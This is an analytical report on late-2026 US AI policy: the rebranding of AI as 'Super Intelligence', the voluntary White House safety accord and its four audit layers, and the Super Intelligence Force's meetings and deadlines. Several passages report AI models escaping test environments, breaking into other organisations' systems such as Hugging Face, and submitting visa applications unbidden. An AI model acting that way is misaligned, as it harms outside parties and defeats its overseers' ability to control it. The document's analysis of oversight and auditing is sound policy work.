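Companies were using "superintelligence" loosely before Trump did. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was turning its aim towards "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", which suggests he already knew of looser senses. That summer Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them reach their goals, which sounds more like a product than the end of human invention. Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025. But people at these companies still use the older sense. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer,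 as recently warning that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

### One word read two ways

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. In the preamble, they defined superintelligence as systems able to outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and welcomed the health and prosperity that AI tools might bring.

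Under the administration's definition, the signatories' sentence would demand a ban on developing any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The ban would cover every chatbot, as well as spam filters and the software that reads mammograms. Hinton and Bengio would be calling for an end to their own field, even though the text's preamble praises what the field has produced.

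Most people come across such demands in a headline or a press conference question, though nobody who reads the whole statement would make that mistake. In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. An official who has spent two months writing "Super Intelligence" for everything from translation software to weather models could sincerely reply that the senator wants to ban all of these.

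The term can also cause the opposite confusion. In the administration's vocabulary, the Super Intelligence Force is a task force on AI policy. Trump announced it as a way to coordinate "the effort of the Federal Government" and keep America in the lead. A reader who knows the term from Bostrom would take a force with that job for a state programme to build machines that outthink humanity before anyone else does.

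This second misreading matters to the dispute with France. The French plan dealt with dangerous models, including ones that might escape human control. If a White House official responds to such a plan by pointing to an "AI task force", readers might well ask what the task force does about dangerous models. They may not ask this about a "Super Intelligence Force", because the name suggests that dealing with such models is its whole purpose. There is no evidence that the official was relying on this, but readers of the coverage could easily have been misled anyway.

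### The argument over the name

The order makes the supporters' fullest case for the new term. It says the technologies that American innovators are building "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old term came into use. According to the order, frontier systems now do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. They amplify human ingenuity and let people do what was previously impossible in science and medicine. The order says that as these systems improve, they represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Guy Zidkia, the founder of the AI company mylo AI, told Giella that the new term does not create a technological revolution but acknowledges the direction of one already under way.

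Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, shared Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". He complained in 1969 that it had a "pejorative air", and his research group had preferred phrases such as "complex information processing". It is reasonable to worry that some listeners take "artificial" to mean fake, as in "artificial flowers", even though defenders of the name usually say it means made by people, as in "artificial lake".

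This is a decent argument for dropping "artificial" but a much weaker one for choosing "super", because the order's reasons concern frontier systems and its definition covers everything. That includes spam filters, which have not opened a new era. Supporters could answer that names often start with the most impressive members of a group and spread to the rest, and that Kratsios's draft may yet narrow the definition. Until it does, calling the new name "much more accurate" is wrong for most of the systems it covers.

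Critics' most obvious objection is that the term already had a meaning. Croxton (2026) wrote in *'Super Intelligence'* on the evening of the speech that Trump was trying to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. A partial reply is that the industry normally writes one word, while the administration writes two, with capitals. That distinction might work in a statute, but it can't be heard in speech, and it has already been lost in print. Newsweek's headline uses "superintelligence" for Trump's term, as does the summary above Dickey's article for privacy professionals. The Norwegian report on the diplomats' instructions translated it as "superintelligens", the ordinary Norwegian word for Bostrom's concept. Allies who work in other languages may have no easy way to distinguish the two.

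Lawyers worry about a more mundane problem, which is that federal documents will now use "SI" while statutes, state laws, contracts and suppliers' questionnaires continue to use "AI". Dickey sees the practical problem as managing two vocabularies that may not match in every setting. Wiley's lawyers add that international industry standards could also diverge from federal usage. For now, a company can deal with most of this by adding a sentence to its policies that treats the two terms as equivalent. The problem would become harder only if Congress defined Super Intelligence separately.

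Some politicians refuse to use the new term. On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying artificial intelligence "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted on 1 December that from next year Congress would not use "SI" either, except for a frontier language model that had reached, or was close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". This would in effect keep the term's older meaning. In a social media post, Trump called anyone who still says artificial intelligence "the enemy", which has made the choice of term a sign of political loyalty as well as a description.

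G7 governments have to agree on the wording of a joint text. Since October all American diplomats have had instructions to use "Super Intelligence", so the other governments would have to adopt a term that their own laws don't contain, or find a phrase that avoids both it and "artificial intelligence". Negotiators can solve this, and no account of the French plan's failure blames the name, but it gives them one more thing to settle before they reach the substance.

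The renamed offices, the mixed vocabulary on federal websites, California's counter-order and the muddled spelling are all on record, but Trump's reason for the change is much less certain. A simple explanation is that he likes the sound of the new word, which is the reason he keeps giving, and he had already renamed the Gulf of Mexico and the Defense Department. He announced the name in the same passage as his attack on international control, which could suggest that he also meant to take a frightening word away from the people who want to ban what it describes, but no known document supports this. On 4 December he was still defending the name. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said, though he added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

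## 29 September 2026: six companies sign the White House accord

On the day he gave AI its new official name, Trump had lunch at the White House with the leaders of America's biggest technology companies. He and six of the executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities". The accord has one page of text and one of signatures. Kanchwala (2026) pointed out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the administration's new term appears only in the title.

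Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, where he is president. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which makes the Grok models and now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX, so some lists give the sixth company as xAI and others as SpaceX. Nvidia is a slightly odd member because it mainly sells the chips on which the others train their models.

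Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, came to the lunch but did not sign. It is unclear why Microsoft and Amazon did not join the accord. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, among the guests. Kanchwala adds Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir.

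The companies had been divided over safety before the signing. Earlier in September Amodei had called on the leading developers to slow down, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had also wanted safety measures to catch up. Huang and Zuckerberg had played down the danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counted four cases at Anthropic alone in which Claude models had reached the internet during an evaluation and entered other organisations' systems.

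Voters were also uneasy about AI five weeks before the midterm elections. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development. The accord that both Amodei and Huang were willing to sign includes no commitment to slow development.

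### The four layers

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's text. The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", then sets out "four layers of controls and audits". The company runs three layers itself and picks the outsider who runs the remaining one.

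The layer closest to the model is "robust internal controls". A company's own staff monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". On paper, the controls cover more dangers than the June framework and start earlier. The earlier start is valuable because several of the year's incidents happened while companies were still testing their models.

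Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the clause in full. The companies promise to *ensure* that their models do not break into systems, but only to *monitor* biological and chemical threats. Suppose a company discovers that its new model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, records the finding and releases the model anyway. It would have broken the spirit of the accord but arguably not this clause, which sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. The word "unintended" is also vague, since a security firm may intend a model to break into a client's network, and so may a criminal with a stolen password. The signatories did not specify whose intentions count, though presumably the developer's do.

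Controls can fail because somebody switches off an alarm or skips a test to meet a launch date. The accord therefore has each company "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work as intended and that staff fix any problems. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises the emails behind the story, in which executives pressed for faster testing. To stop this, an internal team would have needed the power to overrule those executives. The accord does not specify whether "empower" includes the power to delay a launch, or whether the team must be separate from the people who built the controls.

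An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This should catch problems that employees have missed or would rather not report. But the company decides what is intended. If it decides that its model should refuse 95% of requests for help with dangerous pathogens, and the auditor finds that it refuses 96%, the controls are working as intended. The auditor has no clear duty to ask whether 95% is good enough. The company can also choose whether the auditor tests the model at all.

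Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted that the pact names no auditors. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that it also fails to define who is qualified to be one, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wrote that two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules on who may offer them, but the text of the pact supports her criticism.

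An independent board committee receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. This addresses the risk that managers hide bad news. The text does not make clear what the committee must be independent of, what its members need to know about AI, or whether it can block a release. Independence is especially hard to judge at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

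The reports go only to the board. None of the four layers requires a company to show its findings to the government, another developer or the public. The companies did agree to meet regularly to update their safety standards and share best practices, but they could do so without disclosing any audits. Other governments have no role. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington a week earlier, but the accord does not require companies to give that channel any information. The accord had no timetable until the Force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines on 3 December.

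### The comparison with financial auditing

The design resembles financial controls at large companies. Staff record the payments, internal auditors check the procedures, an outside accounting firm examines the books, and an audit committee of the board hears from all of them. Each layer exists because the people below it can make mistakes or have something to hide. This makes sense for AI because an engineer under pressure to launch a model faces much the same temptations as a sales manager at the end of a bad quarter.

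But financial auditing depends heavily on rules from outside the company. An auditor who examines an American company's profits applies accounting standards that the company did not write. A listed company must be audited, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. If the company dismisses its auditor, it must disclose the dismissal and any serious disagreements between them.

Many of these rules followed scandals in which the layers existed but failed. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had internal controls, an audit committee and a famous outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. But Andersen earned about as much from consulting and other services for Enron as from auditing it. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect and discipline audit firms. The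 act also required executives to certify their companies' accounts personally, and those who knowingly sign false ones can go to prison.

The White House accord has the layers but none of this. Desai raises a new form of the Andersen problem when she asks how objective a firm can be about safety controls it helped to design. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. A financial regulator can insist on these things, but the accord lets each company decide whether to require them.

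AI researchers do not yet agree on how to measure whether a model is safe, whereas accountants broadly agree on how to count money. A regulator would not solve this quickly. Two competent firms could examine the same model and reasonably reach different conclusions, which makes the choice of auditor more important.

Supporters of the accord can point out that financial auditing also took time to develop. Many American companies hired auditors before the securities laws of the 1930s required it, and the profession had worked out some of its methods by the time Congress acted. A voluntary start may be the quickest way to find out what an AI audit should contain. This is a good argument for the accord as a first step, but it assumes that another step will follow.

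### Legal force and the ten-person board

Trump took questions on the White House driveway for about half an hour, with the executives standing behind him. In Roll Call's transcript, *Press Gaggle* (2026), a reporter asked who should be held accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking. Trump replied, "It's not AI, it's SI," and talked about the new name. Another reporter asked whether the accord was binding in any way, and Trump said, "I think it's morally binding, yeah."

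The accord is not legally binding. Johnson called it voluntary, Mascellino noted that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. A company that never hired an auditor would face no penalty under the accord.

Older law might apply to a company that broke the accord. The Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies for deceiving consumers by breaking public promises about privacy. A developer that advertised an independent audit and never had one could, in principle, face a similar case. But Trump did not seem to have this in mind. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, and Duball noticed that he left out the trade commission. The agencies he named can investigate a crime after a model has helped someone commit it, but they don't normally check whether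 a company's safety controls work.

The accord leaves room for a law. "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," the signatories wrote, adding that they would carry out the steps even if not required to. Trump signed the accord, but the sentence about laws doesn't commit him to anything, and Duball reports that he still opposes federal legislation on AI. Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) said that the administration was considering whether to turn the agreement into law, but named no official who had said so, and may have been paraphrasing the accord. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump did ask Congress for one AI law that day, to adopt the name Super Intelligence.

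Congress was unlikely to act on its own. Johnson told reporters that consensus was "elusive" and that technological change had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report with proposals for AI legislation.

Trump was also considering a ten-person outside board, which is not part of the accord, to police the safety of AI tools, but he did not suggest any members, according to The Straits Times. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as saying that the group would "watch over the whole enterprise". Kanchwala added that it was unclear whether the board's decisions would carry any force.

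No known report from the following two months shows that Trump appointed the board. He kept a separate promise, to name someone to oversee the agreement, when he put Jay Clayton in charge of the Super Intelligence Force five days later. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force had adopted a charter by mid-October. Trump may have decided that the Force made the board unnecessary, or he may just have been thinking aloud on the driveway. A board of independent experts would not have been equivalent to the Force, but he never said he would appoint independent experts.

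### The argument over self-policing

Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and gave a practical reason for relying on it. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he said. "They're very complex." A developer's own engineers do know its models best and can watch them throughout training, so any system of regulation would need them to do much of the work. But outsiders can do some of it, as American and British government testers had shown with Fable 5, and the accord itself depends on outside evaluators being able to do so.

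A second argument is speed. Trump sees AI as a race with China that has no "second place", and the companies could promise audits in an afternoon, while Congress had spent years failing to agree. Huang denied that safety would slow anyone down, saying there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". But a company that finds a serious flaw a week before a launch has to choose between safety and speed, at least for that week, and the layers exist largely for such cases.

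Zuckerberg argued for the accord on the grounds of public confidence. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), he said that the companies wanted Americans and their customers to be confident "that the technology works in the way that we intend". Several checks by different people should make a company more trustworthy than one check by the people who built the model, but it is unclear how the public would know, because it has no right to read the results.

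The signatories differed in how much they claimed for the accord. Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential", and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start" and said ways to address the risks were "still under discussion". Zuckerberg also used the word "start", but he had been playing down the risks while Amodei had been asking for government guardrails, so the two could have quite different next steps in mind.

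Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute described the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step (Londono 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). He found that other questions about governing frontier AI remained open.

By contrast, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The wording of the layers supports him, since a company sets the controls, decides their purpose and hires someone to confirm that they achieve it. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, as a defender of the accord could point out, but a regulator oversees those auditors.

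Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, doubts that any voluntary scheme can work. In a comment to NPR that Duball quotes, he said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that drive unsafe decisions would reduce the harm. He worries that a company that delays a model for safety bears the losses alone, while much of the harm falls on the public if it doesn't delay. The best reply is that six competitors made the same promise on the same day, so each has less reason to fear that caution will put it behind. But this works only if each company believes the others are keeping their word, and the accord includes no way to check.

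OpenAI's record supports both sides. The day before the lunch, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no law or accord required it to. But its agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, even though its board had set up an independent safety committee in 2024 with the power to delay releases. It is unclear whether the warnings that executives reportedly dismissed reached that committee. If they did not, requiring auditors to report directly to the board could help. If they did and the committee let the work continue, another report to the same people would probably have changed little.

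## October to December 2026: what the Super Intelligence Force is and what it has done

The Force became public on Saturday 3 October, a day before Trump announced it, when the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who was going to lead it. Clayton said the president wanted a group that would make sure "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and put the interests of the American people first, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026).

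Trump followed with a post on Sunday, writing that the Force would pull together the government's work on AI so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as the Associated Press quoted him in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). He wrote that it would also protect the interests of all Americans and improve their lives, and that to do this it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The AI companies had just signed an accord with the president, in which consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations had no visible part.

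The Force reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff. A chief of staff decides much of what reaches a president, so Wiles's views could affect what happens to the Force's advice. Curi reported that she and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had worked privately to encourage some oversight of AI, including the government's voluntary reviews of models.

### Who runs it

Trump named four officials. Clayton chairs the Force, and the other three are vice chairs.

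The director of national intelligence coordinates agencies that mostly belong to other departments, so the job depends more on persuasion than on command. Leading the Force is similar, a comparison Curi also drew. Clayton can also draw on what American spies know about foreign AI programmes. But he was new to intelligence, and his Senate confirmation hearing was only in July. His earlier experience chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, may be more useful for a scheme built on auditors and board committees.

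Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims to consumers and enforces competition law. Competition law could matter here because the accord encourages six rivals to meet regularly and agree on standards. An agreement to run the same safety test is probably harmless, but one to delay launches by the same three months might harm competition.

Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The armed forces buy AI models and also have to defend against them. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the June framework covers. It is also part of the Pentagon, but Michael does not run it. Curi grouped him with David Sacks among those who worry that regulation would slow developers or reduce competition.

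Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, roughly the federal government's human resources department. His office has the least obvious connection with AI safety, but his background is more relevant because he spent much of his career at the Silicon Valley investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Kupor told Curi that he would start by asking for the views of the energy, manufacturing, security and financial services industries.

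None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which tests frontier models for the government.

Carter reported that the Force would also include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, whom the Associated Press did not list. The two accounts are consistent if the four officials run the Force and Vance and Bessent belong to a wider membership. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) supports this reading, describing the four as the officials Trump had named to lead it. No known source gives Vance or Bessent a specific task, and neither was reported at the Force's December meeting with the companies. They probably contribute more political influence than daily work, and Bessent would give supporters of oversight a senior ally inside the group.

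### The charter and the 120 days

The Force held its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October and adopted its charter. Gold reported this from an announcement that Semafor received before other outlets. The charter's full text does not seem to be public, so most of what is known about the Force's duties comes from the announcement and interviews with its leaders.

The Force's main duty is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and determine what the federal government should be responsible for. The second part is harder, because the Force could describe the dangers of a model that helps people make pathogens without deciding whether a federal agency should test models for that danger, or what the agency should do with a bad result.

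Clayton also told the Journal that the Force would prevent overregulation that stifles innovation, according to an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). He gave the interview before the Force adopted its charter, and no known source quotes similar language from the charter, though coverage often treats this aim as part of the Force's mandate.

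In either case, it is a slightly odd instruction for an inquiry, because the Force is supposed to find out how much the government should do and its chairman has already warned against one of the two possible mistakes. The leaders have been much more specific about the dangers of rules than about the dangers of having none, though a defender could fairly say that nobody favours *over*regulation and that Trump's promise to protect Americans covers the opposite mistake. Kupor told Curi that the worst thing to do would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it, because the scheme would have unintended consequences. He also said Trump had ordered the group to let nothing hold up innovation and to keep America ahead while finding a safe path forward.

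Kupor's point about static rules has some merit. A 2023 law about chatbots would have done little to address agents that break into other companies' computers. But a law can require an agency to set thresholds and revise them every year, an approach governments often take with fast-changing technology.

Kupor suggested that the Force's work might lead to AI regulation being divided among existing agencies, though he thought it too early to know. This would suit many uses of AI. The agency that approves medical devices could examine software that reads scans, and bank regulators could examine software that approves loans. It would suit frontier models less well, because the same model may do both jobs and also write code for cyberattacks, so someone would still have to be responsible for the model itself.

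The Force's report is due 120 days after its charter was adopted, according to both Gold and Stan. That puts the deadline at 12 February 2027, though no known source gives the date itself. Counted from Trump's post on 4 October, the 120 days would end on 1 February. Curi understood that the Force would make recommendations to the president, but there is no reported commitment to make them public.

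At the same meeting the Force agreed to commission a separate report on risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel that draws mostly on people outside government. The council will cover three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning work that could help both a drug company and a weapons programme;
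- "model control and accountability", which presumably means whether developers can keep their models within bounds, and who answers for it when they can't.

This is a good list. Under the June framework, hacking skill is the only criterion for which models the government should look at, so the council could conclude that the threshold misses two of the three areas. But reports of the meeting give no date for the council's work, which would have to finish well before 12 February to be of much use to the Force.

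### Legal basis, money and powers

Trump's June framework and his renaming of AI both rest on numbered executive orders. No known source cites an executive order or a statute for the Force, only the president's post and a charter that the group itself adopted. A president can properly ask officials who already work for him to meet and write a report without special authority. But doing so gives the Force no legal powers, so it cannot fine a company or demand its records. Trump could dissolve it with another post.

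The coverage mentions no budget, staff, office or director of staff for the force. Its members run agencies with thousands of employees and could lend it some of them, which would be normal for a temporary group.

There is also no evidence that the Force can test a model. Curi reported that the Commerce Department manages the government's voluntary reviews and had used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and, by early October, Google. The Force's closest connection to testing is Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Stan reported that Cairncross and Clayton would run a working group on the accord. Cairncross was also one of the two White House officials due to oversee staff from the Commerce Department's testing centre. The Force may therefore hear about test results quickly, though another office would run the tests.

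The Force also cannot block a model. The government is known to have forced a frontier model offline only once, in June, using the Commerce Department's export controls. If the Force decided that a new model was too dangerous to release, it would have to persuade the Commerce Department, the president or the company to stop the release.

The Force might well succeed. Reuters described it as "a group of advisers", but they include the head of the trade commission and a man who can see the president about intelligence matters. An AI company would be unwise to ignore a call from them. It is hard to judge how far that informal power goes, because the Force has not yet had a public disagreement with a company that refused a request.

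### Late reports and rogue agents

The first case before the Force, according to Stan, was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In the week of the first meeting, the four leaders also wrote to all AI companies, warning that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility".

The complaint about lateness was justified. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over the summer, OpenAI and other firms disclosed similar breakouts, often weeks or months late, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story. In some cases they did so only after independent researchers had found out. Such delays can do damage. If an agent gets into one hospital's network through a flaw in its scheduling software, other hospitals have a chance to fix the flaw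 if they hear about it the same day, but two months later is probably too late.

But the Force did not say what it would do to a company that reported late. According to a Bloomberg report that Stan relayed, the White House said the meeting had not discussed any new laws or rules. The leaders threatened companies over a duty they had not defined, and apparently did not consider how to enforce it at the meeting. Companies that remembered the events of June may still have taken the threat seriously.

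Michael has the job of supplying the missing definition. Stan reported that Michael would build a system for AI developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. In September the June framework still had no public standard for reporting incidents, so the system would fill a gap. It could be the most useful thing the Force produces. Michael's scepticism of regulation makes him an unusual choice to design it, but companies may be more willing to confide in an official who doesn't want to regulate them.

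At the meeting on 12 November, Michael cited "progress" on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, according to an administration spokesperson. The story included no draft, date or definition of an incident. As far as outsiders can tell, it is still undecided whether a developer must report a model that tried and failed to leave its test environment, how many hours the developer would have to report it, and whether the office that receives the report could pass it to the police.

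The Force also considered ways to let banks, energy companies and emergency services report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. These organizations often have good reasons to keep quiet about an attack. A power company that reports one may be giving evidence to its regulator and to customers who want to sue.

American law already gives some protection of this kind. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 supports businesses in sharing information about digital threats with each other and with the government. It also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. The Express Tribune reported that the act was due to expire in December. Only Congress can extend it. The Force was discussing how to encourage companies to share more as the expiry date approached.

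### The deadlines of 3 December

On 3 December the Force met representatives of the six companies that had signed the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists Clayton, the three vice chairs and Kratsios among those present. The accord, by then nine weeks old, had set no dates for the companies' promises. At the meeting the companies agreed to some dates, which the White House published that evening on one of its X accounts.

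| Deadline | What each company is to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a launch |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must be finished |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline may be |
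| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is keeping to the accord | What happens if the committee does not meet |

Without a date, a company could put off hiring an auditor indefinitely. A company that promises to hire one by New Year's Eve has four weeks to find a firm and sign a contract, and the Force can ask in January whether it did.

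The sequence is less reassuring, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check against. This could work well if the auditors spend January telling the companies where their drafts are weak. It could also lead to the conflict of interest that Avani Desai had warned about, with auditors judging controls they helped to design.

The board committees may also meet too early. They are due to review compliance with the accord in January, but as Stan pointed out, nothing requires the auditors to have finished by then. A committee that met on 20 January might have only a contract with an auditor, a roadmap and a set of draft standards to review, with no outside evidence on whether the controls worked. This is also the weakest of the five commitments, because each company only "will aim to" have its committee meet by the deadline,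 according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story.

A small change in wording may also cause trouble. In September the companies promised that their models would not get into technical systems in "unintended ways". The December statement has them building controls to stop models from doing so in "unexpected ways". If a developer's model had already broken out of a test environment three times, a fourth breakout would be unintended but hardly unexpected. The two words were probably meant to mean the same thing, but an auditor will have to choose between them.

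At the meeting, the Force and the companies also "reiterated the government's assessment" that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. The statement showed that the Force also serves as a place where the government and the companies agree on what to tell a nervous public.

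### If a company misses a date

The pledges remain voluntary, Stan reported, and no known source mentions a penalty for missing one of the new dates.

The public might not notice if a company missed any commitment other than the roadmap, which is the only item the companies have agreed to announce. The reported commitments don't require a company to name its auditor, publish its standards, or disclose whether its board committee has met. Unless the Force chooses to publish a list in January, the public will have to rely on what each company says about itself.

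Curi reported that Kupor and other administration officials believe outside audits and direct reports to boards have severe consequences under securities law, and that these consequences rival traditional government oversight. The argument seems to be that once an auditor tells the board that the company's controls on hacking don't work, the directors can't claim they didn't know. If the company keeps assuring investors that its models are safe, and an agent then does enormous damage and the share price collapses, shareholders can sue for having been misled and the SEC can investigate. On this reasoning, a board that knows the risks has a strong reason to fix the controls first.

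This is the administration's best argument for the accord, and Clayton's years at the SEC make it more believable that someone has thought it through. Directors may fear securities law more than they fear breaking a promise to the president. But relying on securities law leaves three large gaps. The law protects investors from deception, so a company that caused harm without misleading them or losing much of its value might have little to fear. It also tends to take effect after the damage is done. And this approach depends on an audit report, so it has the least effect on a company that misses the first deadline and says nothing.

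Ferguson's commission might act against a company that falsely claims to have an auditor, but it would be harder to call a company deceptive for merely being late. For now, the most realistic sanction may be criticism from the president on social media.

### Doubts about the Force

Some of the unease is about having an intelligence chief in charge. Spy agencies sometimes want to keep a software flaw secret to use it against a foreign government, while a hospital wants it patched immediately. A frontier model that finds thousands of such flaws makes this old conflict much larger, and Clayton's office is close to the spy agencies' side. Intelligence officials are also used to working in secret, which does not fit easily with consulting churches and consumer groups.

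There is still a reasonable case for him. Much of the evidence about dangerous models, including what foreign governments do with them, is classified, and someone in charge should be able to read it. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, went further in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, arguing that the national security community should help decide which safety measures come first. He suggested a link through a laboratory that has tested frontier models, such as Sandia National Laboratories. The administration has made no known statement about the conflict over software flaws. Its general answer is Clayton's, that the president wanted the interests of the American people put first.

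The companies' influence is a more serious problem because it affects the Force's purpose. Under the December agreement, the companies write their own standards and choose who checks them. Kupor told Curi that the Force would stay in close touch with the companies, but there is no known report of it meeting the religious, consumer or public interest groups that Trump had listed. It may have held such meetings without publicity, and it could still hold them before February.

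Nguyen accepts that self-regulation can work, but he wrote that "no one will trust the six AI companies" if they alone decide what safety means, what to measure and who judges the results. He expects them to look mainly at whether AI can develop itself, how skilled it is in hacking, biology and chemistry, and how controllable it is. Security officials would also want to know whether a model can work out classified information, and civil society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal details.

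He predicted that Clayton would tacitly approve the companies setting up a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes rules for its own members. Clayton knows the model from finance, where he oversaw the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as head of the SEC. That authority has thousands of members and an independent board with directors who represent the public interest. Nguyen wanted an AI version to include hospitals and banks that use frontier models, government laboratories and public interest groups. Members whose advice the body rejected would be able to say so in public or take the matter to a government overseer. He also wanted it to give allies such as Britain's AI Security Institute a forum.

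Nothing like this had appeared by early December. The commitments of 3 December are weaker in one important respect, because each company sets its own minimum and the six minimums need not match. The comparison with finance also makes the accord look stronger than it is. American law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join the financial authority, which can fine them or expel them from the business. An AI body that a company could leave whenever it disliked a rule would have much less power over its members.

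Kupor responded to such doubts by saying that the administration is paying attention. He told Curi, "Our obligation is to demonstrate to the American people that this is good", and said it must also take their anxieties seriously. That statement will not reassure anyone who suspects that the Force has already reached its conclusion. He conceded that members had different views, but insisted that they all agreed with the president on the need to win.

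The Force has published little. After two months, the public record consists largely of Trump's post, some interviews, statements about meetings and the list of deadlines. Kupor has said that the aim is not to write a "Ph.D. dissertation", which is a fair reason to keep the report short but doesn't justify leaving the charter unpublished.

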